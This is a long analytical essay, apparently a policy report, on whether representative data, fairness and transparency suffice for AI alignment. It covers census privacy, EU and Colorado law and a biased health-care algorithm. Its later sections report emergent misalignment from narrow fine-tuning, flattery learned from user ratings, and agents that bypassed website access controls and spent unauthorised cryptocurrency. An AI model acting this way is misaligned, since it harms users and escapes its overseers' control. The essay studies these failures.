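The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its own tests showed that outsiders could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking records to commercial data. As the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) explains, the Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. It did add noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts.

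The same amount of noise matters more in a small community. An error of five people is 10 per cent of a village of 50 but only 0.01 per cent of a city of 50,000. Datta and colleagues report that differential privacy reduced the population counts of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34 per cent. But that figure comes from a talk in October 2020, before the Bureau had published any 2020 counts. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI, 2021) explained that the Bureau's first five test releases all used a setting with high privacy and lower accuracy. The 34 per cent figure is therefore better evidence about an early setting than about the published census.

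Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, studied later test data, which the Bureau made by applying its 2020 privacy method to the 2010 census. The privacy noise caused an average error of 4.9 people in a census block's population, slightly less than the 5.5 people the Bureau estimated for errors from missing or miscounting residents. An error of that size is still large for many blocks, since half of all inhabited blocks have 23 people or fewer.

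For racial and ethnic groups, the errors were about as large as under swapping, the method the Bureau used from 1990 to 2010, which exchanged the records of similar households in different places. But swapping had left each block's total population exact. The new method's raw noise was especially large for Hispanic and multiracial people because their totals combine several noisy counts. Adding four equally noisy counts, for example, doubles the typical error. The Bureau's later processing removed much of this noise.

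Better settings and processing therefore reduced the conflict but didn't end it. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the aim of protecting people's data but found that the system had delayed releases, reduced the amount of data available and lowered the quality of some of it. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) found that analysts could still predict individuals' race accurately despite the added noise. This need not violate differential privacy, which limits what a person's own record reveals but not what others can infer from general patterns.

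In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* banned noise in new census publications. The order makes "coarsening", such as rounding figures or combining areas, the preferred method and allows the Bureau to withhold data only as a last resort. Its stated priority is accurate and objective information, and critics had said that noise made the statistics less trustworthy.

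But the ban may mean less data about small groups. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the data published about small areas and groups, and says the Bureau is exploring ways to meet their needs. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expected most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable, according to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

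Coarsening can also fail to protect privacy. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, imagines two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company, and a bureau that publishes only combined figures for the two businesses. If the bureau reports 50 workers in one town and people already know that the brewery employs 40, they can work out that the bottling company employs 10.

### How a developer can choose

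A developer should first check whether a conflict is avoidable. Volunteers may be able to supply the data for a fairness test, and a readable model may make surrogate explanations unnecessary. If a conflict remains, the developer can measure how much of one criterion it would have to give up to gain more of another. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) proposes charts of the available combinations of accuracy, fairness and privacy, so that people can choose among them.

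Suppose a hospital has two models for detecting a disease. The first misses 4 per cent of cases in a large group and 6 per cent in a small one, but protects privacy poorly. The second protects privacy well but misses 5 and 12 per cent respectively. These error rates can't determine how many extra missed cases are acceptable to prevent a leak. A cancer-screening service might reasonably choose the first model, while a clinic might choose the second if patients could lose their jobs were their diagnosis leaked.

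People affected by a system may not see these criteria as separate. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), a study of public attitudes to automated decisions, participants treated privacy, accuracy and security as part of fairness. Some thought leaked data could lead to discrimination.

Developers can also make such choices without noticing. The Data Foundation's explainer on the Commerce Department's order warns that "a policy choice can hide inside technical work". With differential privacy, someone has to decide how much noise to add to each table. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), summarising the researcher danah boyd, explains that the Census Bureau had to favour the accuracy of some tables over others to stay within its overall privacy limit. Likewise, an engineer who set ε at the hospital would be deciding how much accuracy patients in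 the smaller group should give up for everyone's privacy.

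## How have laws defined the three criteria?

To make AI systems representative, fair or transparent, legislatures have to write duties that companies can carry out and officials can check. Most of these laws regulate what companies do and publish, and few set a standard for how a system must behave. Governments also disagree about what fairness means. Colorado passed a law against AI systems that put protected groups at an unlawful disadvantage, and the US government argued in court that the law itself was discriminatory.

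### Representative data in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk just because many people use it.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, ties these requirements to the system's intended purpose. The data must have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom the system will be used and, when relevant, take account of the place and setting of use. A developer who trained a CV sorter only on Spanish applications might struggle to justify selling it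 to Finnish employers, even if the data perfectly represented applicants in Spain.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify whether a "representative" dataset must match each group's share of the population or include enough examples of every group, and Article 10 sets no minimum number of examples or maximum error rate. A developer could therefore defend either a proportional dataset or one with equal numbers from each group, even if a system trained on the second worked much better for a small group.

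Compliance therefore depends largely on the developer's procedures. Developers have to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take steps to reduce them, and identify gaps. They also have to address their assumptions about what the data is meant to measure. This could reveal faults that developers would miss by only counting the people in each group. The developer of the US health-care algorithm, for instance, would have had to consider whether costs were a good measure of medical need.

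### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company often needs data on race, religion or health to check for bias, but EU law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems.

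A bank that wants to check whether its credit model wrongly rejects members of an ethnic minority may use data on ethnicity only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must then protect people's identities, control and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended limiting the exception to what is strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text does so.

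These conditions reduce the conflict between privacy and fairness, but they could make the results harder to verify. An outside auditor may be unable to repeat the bank's calculations without the data. Once the bank has deleted the data, it would have to collect it again to check whether the bias had returned.

### What Europe requires companies to disclose

Three articles of the AI Act set out its main transparency duties.

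| Article | Who discloses, and to whom | What they disclose | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers of high-risk systems, to the organisations that use them | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 50 | Developers and users of certain systems, to the public | That people are dealing with AI, or that AI made or altered some content | August 2026, or December 2026 for the marking of content by older systems |
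| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, to regulators, companies that build on the models, and the public | Technical documentation, and a public summary of the training content | August 2025 |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation, because users must be able to interpret a system's output. A chatbot could comply with Article 50 by identifying itself as AI and then give biased advice. Article 53 requires developers to give the public some information about a model's training data. None of the three articles requires a developer to publish the values its model should follow.

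The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, including Articles 10 and 13, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. After the deadline, a developer can keep selling a system that was already on the market, as long as its design does not change significantly. For example, a CV sorter first sold in November 2027 could remain on sale without meeting Article 10.

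One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, regulators presume that a company complies with a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. That standard covers how a company organises its work, so developers still had no harmonised standard for judging whether data is representative enough.

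Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus allowed more time but did not fix the Act, which Raposo thinks demands too much of high-risk systems. The delay also has a drawback for people who want strict rules, since job applicants must wait another 16 months for the protection of Article 10.

### Colorado's law against unequal effects

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included "impact", a hiring tool could break the law by putting Black applicants at an unlawful disadvantage, even if it never received applicants' race. This is close to group fairness, but the law did not specify a statistic such as demographic parity or equal error rates.

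The law required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. Developers had to document their training data, tests and known risks. Organisations using the systems had to assess their impact every year and give reasons to people they turned down. If a company met these requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise. Although the law was about unequal effects, companies could do much of what it required by producing documents.

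The law also exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional unequal effects while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. A Justice Department official said that such laws force models to produce "false results". Government lawyers quoted by Fox News complained that the law put preferred demographic outcomes ahead of "accurate and merit-based outputs".

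Reducing a system's unequal effects can make it less or more accurate, depending on the method. Equalising approval rates can mean ignoring accurate predictions, but the companies in the *Gender Shades* audit narrowed the gaps between groups by reducing their systems' errors. Colorado's law did not require equal approval rates, so the federal objection about accuracy applies to only some ways of complying. The objection to the diversity exemption is stronger, because better predictions cannot settle whether companies may treat groups differently to make up for past discrimination.

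### Colorado's turn to transparency

Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new act drops the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. People can still sue under existing discrimination laws, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) notes that the act sets out how courts divide fault between developers and users.

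The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) relies mainly on transparency. From 1 January 2027, organisations must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence a decision about matters such as a job, home or loan. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn it and must not simply defer to the tool.

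The right to a review could help people more than disclosure alone, but reviewers have to notice the tool's mistakes, which the clinicians who worked with biased models often failed to do. A review of one case also cannot reveal a pattern. If a tool rejects 40 of every 100 men and 60 of every 100 women, each rejected woman could receive an accurate description of her own case without learning about the gap.

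Colorado's attorney general was still drafting the detailed rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The federal government has continued to object to such state rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal named Colorado's original law, which the state had already repealed.

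### The federal order on "woke AI"

President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid, and criticises AI images that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini's did.

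This federal order defines bias as something a developer adds to a model's answers. Colorado's 2024 law defined it as an unlawful disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. If a model learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men, Colorado's law could have treated that preference as discrimination. Under the federal order, the preference might be acceptable because nobody added it deliberately, while a correction that raised women's scores might count as ideological.

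In follow-up guidance in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and for a way to report answers that break the principles. The order also lets vendors be open about ideological judgements by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Compliance therefore depends largely on documentation. Officials do not have to approve individual answers, but a vendor could supply every document without showing that its model is neutral.

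### Promises in California and pass marks in China

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The largest of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, though the company decides much of what the framework promises. The law barely covers everyday values, so a company could comply while its chatbot flattered or stereotyped users.

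China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* specify whose values a model should follow. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination, and improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee added numerical tests. Human testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of questions it should answer.

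Unlike most of the European and American rules, these tests measure a model's behaviour directly, but they measure it against the government's values. A model could pass while withholding political information that its users want, which would align it well with the state but badly with those users.

### Does compliance change how systems behave?

There is no evidence yet that Article 10 or either of Colorado's laws has improved AI systems, because none of them has come into force. An older law in New York City suggests that such laws may not improve systems even once they are in force. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. An employer that publishes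 this figure has met the audit requirement, because the law sets no minimum ratio.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools.

Supporters of specific duties can reply that a vaguer law would be worse. If a law only required AI to be "aligned with human values", companies would not know what to do, and officials could punish answers they disliked. A regulator can check whether a company met a specific duty, such as testing its system for bias, and the test records may later help someone prove discrimination. The fall in scores on the Transparency Index suggests that companies disclose less when disclosure is voluntary.

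Companies may do only what the regulator checks. A bank could hire consultants to document its data, name a manager responsible for bias and keep every record for three years without changing its credit model. Its compliance would then be weak evidence that the model treated borrowers well.

Rules provide better evidence when they require claims that outsiders can test. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the maker of a CV-sorting tool may have to report how accurate it is for older applicants. An employer could check that figure against the tool's results on its own applicants, but could not check a statement that the maker has a policy on bias in the same way.

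## Can a system meet all three criteria and still be misaligned?

A system can have representative data, treat groups equally and be open to inspection, yet still pursue the wrong goal. No widely used system clearly meets all three criteria, so a practical way to judge whether they are sufficient is to ask whether meeting them would have prevented known failures. Meeting them would have done more to prevent a health-care algorithm from overlooking sick patients than to prevent a chatbot from flattering its users or AI agents from ignoring access controls.

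### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

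The tool was fair by one standard measure, because its scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. It also did not use race. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But the programme was meant for people who needed care, and the scores were a poor measure of need. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because Black patients had more trouble getting it and less reason to trust the health system. A tool that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. *Risk scores,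 label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats this as a well-known case of label bias, in which the outcome a model learns to predict differs systematically from the one people care about.

To measure the effect, Obermeyer's team simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The team then trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and compared the 3 per cent of patients that each model ranked highest.

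| Target | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets sound reasonable, but choosing illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method, so a lack of representative data was not the main problem.

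Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but corrected little of the error. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with an expected 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the people at each score who were sickest according to the researchers' own model's predictions would have raised the figure to 26.9 per cent.

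The tool did fail one fairness test, because its scores were not calibrated for health, so the fairness measure was mis-specified in this case. But an auditor has to know the right target before choosing the statistic, and the target cannot be derived from the statistic. A wrong target can also harm every group equally. If people with depression got too little treatment whatever their race, a tool that predicted costs would underestimate their needs in every group, and a comparison by race would show no disparity.

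The case is better evidence for transparency. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the cause of the disparity because they had the tool's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as data on what later happened to patients. The *Gender Shades* audit could not do this for face recognition. But knowing the objective was not enough, and they needed health records to show why predicting costs was a mistake. Predicting costs was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used tools, including this one, by how well they did it.

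### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a developer who skimmed the data might not notice it.

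A demographically representative group of programmers would not have prevented this failure, because their code would still have been flawed. A fairness test could also miss the problem, since the model might recommend bank robbery equally often to everyone. Even if the developer had disclosed that it was adding 6,000 examples of car advice, few readers would have expected the model to start recommending crimes.

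The content of the data clearly matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origins of the internal features that cause emergent misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that attribute a "malicious persona" to models, and studies how the new training data relates to what the model has already learned. Neither explanation depends on which groups of people the data covers.

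Interpretability was more useful. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in misaligned models. The feature sometimes revealed misalignment before tests of the models' answers did. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to remove the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code.

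Asking a model about itself is less reliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports on versions of one model trained on six kinds of harmful data, such as risky financial advice. Some described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned.

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. When Wang's team used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained one had become slightly incoherent. The experiments therefore show that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does in ordinary products.

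### Flattery and agents that exceed their instructions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o much too flattering. According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a hurried and hostile forum post, the model became sycophantic because OpenAI trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

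Better sampling of users would not fix this. Suppose that in every group, 70 per cent of people give a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan, and 50 per cent give one to accurate criticism. A developer could collect ratings from a perfectly representative sample of the population, find equal satisfaction in every group and publish the whole method. The model would still learn to praise bad plans, including ones that would lose people their savings, because the ratings record whether people liked an answer, not whether it helped them.

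AI agents, which carry out tasks using software and websites, have failed in more alarming ways. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions. One agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another, during a test, spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it.

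These agents had not treated one demographic group worse than another, and it is not obvious how more representative data would have stopped them. Transparency helped more, but only partly. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether the action was ethical or permitted, then gone ahead. Although that reasoning was available to read, OpenAI discovered most of the 19 incidents months after they happened. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation.

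Public disclosure was also slow. In a separate incident involving a wiki, OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

### Three sources of misalignment

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one person (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent). An employer and an employee may want different things, and the employer cannot watch everything the employee does. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI and finds three sources of misalignment. A system's objective may differ from what people want, people may be unable to observe or verify what it does, and the people it serves or affects may disagree with one another.

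Reducing one of these problems does not necessarily reduce the others. LaCroix points out that a system can be accurate and transparent but still misaligned if it serves one group at another's expense. The table below applies this account to the three criteria.

| Source of misalignment | Example | How the criteria help | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | A tool predicts costs instead of medical need | Disclosure can reveal the objective, and comparing groups can expose its errors | Errors that harm every group equally |
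| Unequal information | OpenAI learns months later what its agents did | Interpretability and reasoning text can reveal some causes | Faults that nobody looks for in time |
| Differing principals | A lender and its borrowers want different policies | Surveys can show what each group wants, and fairness statistics can show who bears the errors | Who has the right to decide |

LaCroix separates the people who build, sell, regulate or use a system from those it affects. The patients the health-care tool overlooked were in the second group. They had no say in choosing its target, and collecting more records about them would not have given them a say. LaCroix therefore sees alignment as a problem of governance, in which institutions must decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

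Emergent misalignment fits this account less well. LaCroix holds that an AI system has no values beyond the objective people program into it, but nobody programmed GPT-4o to recommend bank robbery. The developers did not know what the model had learned, so this could be a case of unequal information, but the model would still have had the harmful tendency if they had known.

The criteria usually apply to a single model, but harm can come from how people and models work together. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) gives the example of police who use an algorithm to decide where to patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police records list 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. If the police always patrol the neighbourhood with more recorded crime, they will find new offences only there, and the gap in the records will keep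 growing. The algorithm reports the records correctly and doesn't need to use anyone's race.

In another of their examples, a child-welfare agency introduced a model that predicted risk more accurately than existing practice, but caseworkers overrode it more often than was justified, which an audit of the model alone would have missed.

### Two lists from alignment research

Alignment researchers have their own criteria for a good system. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *AI Alignment*, a 2023 survey led by Jiaming Ji, lists robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. A robust system behaves well in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, a controllable one lets people direct and correct it, and an ethical one follows human norms and values.

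These lists overlap with the three criteria. Interpretability is a kind of transparency, and unfair treatment of a group would violate harmlessness and ethicality. Neither list mentions representation, but a face-recognition program that fails on people missing from its training data is not robust.

The lists cover several of the failures more directly than the three criteria do. Flattery violates honesty, recommending a bank robbery violates harmlessness, and evading access controls violates controllability. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes a similar change of emphasis, from preventing biased or harmful answers to controlling systems much more capable than people.

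But the lists' advantage comes partly from their vagueness. Almost any failure violates "ethicality", so an auditor can learn little from the word about what to check. The lists also don't specify whose interests matter. A tool that predicts costs may be helpful to a hospital that wants to save money but not to a patient who needs a nurse.

It is also hard to show that a system satisfies either the lists or the three criteria. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, observe that calling an AI system compassionate is a claim about what it would do in many different circumstances, including ones it has never encountered. The same applies to honesty and controllability. An auditor can examine a model's data and past decisions, but can only use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

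### Do bias and loss of control have a common cause?

Supporters of the three criteria can reply that nobody meant them to be sufficient. Christian's book goes on to discuss reinforcement, imitation and uncertainty, which would make little sense if he thought the three criteria were enough. The cases are therefore an objection to using the criteria as a complete test, but they don't show whether the criteria are necessary.

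Christian's view also suggests a more ambitious reply, that bias in today's systems and loss of control over future ones have the same cause. In both, a machine optimises a proxy for what people want. Gabriel and Ghazavi make a similar connection when they describe biased algorithms as a form of "social value misalignment" and then discuss agents that earn high scores by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. If a developer judges a cleaning robot only by visible dirt, for instance, the robot may learn to ignore dirt under the furniture.

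The proxy explanation fits the health-care tool, which predicted cost instead of need, and GPT-4o, which learned to win approval instead of helping. It may also fit the agents. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's automated graders probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, which made later cheating more likely. Bengio was writing about a different incident and inferring the cause from outside the company. But in the hospital-data case, OpenAI found that a grader had marked some of the agent's answers correct, and it says it has since improved its grading.

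If bias and control problems have a common cause, experience with bias should help with control. Someone who has learned from the health-care tool to ask what a score measures will ask the same about an automated grader. But the two problems can still need different tests. Comparing patients by race exposed the tool's wrong target because the errors fell unevenly across races. The same comparison would not detect an agent that cheats for all users alike.

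Emergent misalignment is also hard to explain as the pursuit of a proxy. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, just as its examples taught, and the harm came from how that training changed its behavior on other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring on real programming tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Emergent misalignment and the pursuit of a proxy seem to overlap only partly.

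Loss of control also requires a system that can plan. Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argue that a very capable agent would have reason to stay switched on and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it succeed. A credit model makes no plans, so its bias can do serious harm without creating this danger. Shao (2026), in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*, reports that Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, likewise treats agents that pursue their goals in unexpected ways and systems that escape human control as separate concerns.

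### Can a system be aligned without meeting the criteria?

**Representation.** AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, can do its job without data about people, and so can software that controls a warehouse's cooling. LaCroix thinks AlphaFold was comparatively easy to align because it has a narrow, well-defined target and few people have a direct stake in it.

Systems that make decisions about people don't strictly need representative data either. A clinic could invite everyone over 65 for a flu vaccination using a rule that a doctor wrote, with no training data. The system needs to work well for the people it is used on, and an auditor can test that directly.

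Value representation is not always necessary or even desirable. An assistant that manages one person's calendar doesn't need to reflect a nation's opinions. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that people in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of those with higher status. A car that ignored this preference would represent those people's views less accurately, but few would call it worse aligned with human values for that reason. People might still reasonably demand a say in the rules these cars follow.

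**Fairness.** An aligned system can affect groups unequally. If the researchers' test sample had the same racial mix as the whole hospital sample, their model of chronic conditions would have selected about 6.7 per cent of Black patients and 2.5 per cent of white patients. The gap violates demographic parity, but it exists because Black patients were sicker. Selecting 3 per cent of each group would have taken places from people with greater need. Equal error rates are not necessary either, as the example of the coins in two rooms showed, and enforcing them can mean levelling down.

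This rules out particular statistics as necessary conditions, but fairness itself may still be one, depending on whose values the system is supposed to serve. A tool that helps a bigoted landlord reject tenants is well aligned with the landlord but badly aligned with a society that values equal treatment, however accurate it is. For systems that distribute care, jobs or liberty on the public's behalf, some form of fairness seems necessary, even if no single formula defines it.

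**Transparency.** If a developer published everything about one copy of a model and kept an identical copy secret, both would still give the same answers to the same requests. They would therefore be equally aligned, if alignment is a matter of behaviour. Opacity makes misalignment harder to find and correct, but it does not by itself make a system behave badly.

On LaCroix's structural account, a system can be misaligned simply because people cannot monitor or verify what it does. This view is persuasive when openness is one of the values at stake. A defendant has a claim to know why a court detained them, so using a secret risk score wrongs them even if the score is accurate. The case for openness is much weaker for a program that predicts protein shapes.

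People also need good reasons to trust a system, and transparency is only one way to get them. A biologist can check AlphaFold's predictions against laboratory measurements without understanding how the program made them. A general-purpose agent is harder to check because it may meet situations that no tester thought of. LaCroix expects alignment to become more difficult as systems take on more kinds of task, spread to more settings and affect more people, partly because they become harder for humans to check. OpenAI's agents fit that expectation, since OpenAI had records of their actions and written reasoning but still took months to notice most of what they had done.

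## What standards have been proposed instead?

The three criteria leave open how to justify a system's values to people who do not share them, and most of the proposed alternatives start from that problem. Some proposals are to choose values by a fair procedure. Others are to derive them from a system's job or to set minimum standards that no vote could lower. Other critics think all of these proposals fail to address the power of the companies that own AI.

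### Principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposes aligning AI with principles that people can accept for different reasons. A Christian and an atheist might both want AI to respect human rights, the Christian because he believes life is sacred and the atheist because he believes rights reduce suffering. Gabriel thinks it is a mistake to look for the one true morality and build it into machines. Even someone who found it could not prove it to everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live.

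Human rights are a promising start, but they involve a trade-off. Rights against being harmed have wide support but rule out only certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

Gabriel also considers voting and the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Nautilus describes five studies, with 2,508 participants, that applied this kind of thought experiment to principles for AI. People who did not know their own position in a group were more likely to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off first.

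Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turn this approach into a standard for alignment by arguing that AI should follow whatever principles a fair process produces. They object to two popular targets, following people's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that neither determines what a system should do in every situation or adequately addresses the need to justify the system to the people it affects.

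*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes alignment as a relationship between an assistant, its user, its developer and society. An aligned assistant satisfies their moral claims without favouring one party disproportionately. Suppose a user asks for 50 fake reviews attacking a rival's restaurant. An assistant that followed the user's intentions would write them, but the rival and the diners who read reviews have claims too. An assistant that steered the user towards its developer's advertisers would favour the developer at the user's expense.

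Fairness here concerns how people choose values and weigh claims, so equal error rates would not establish it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI in some settings must also support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. Representation, on this approach, depends on whether the people affected could accept the principles rather than on who appears in the training data. Transparency is a duty to give public reasons, which a developer could meet without explaining a model's internal workings.

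But people have to agree on what is fair before they can recognise a fair process. A world assembly on AI could give one vote to each country or one to each person, and that choice might determine which principles won. Defenders can reply that people often accept a procedure even when they dislike its result, as most losing voters do after an election. This reply works best where people already share such a procedure, but the users of a single chatbot may live in a hundred countries and have no procedure in common.

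### Standards for a role

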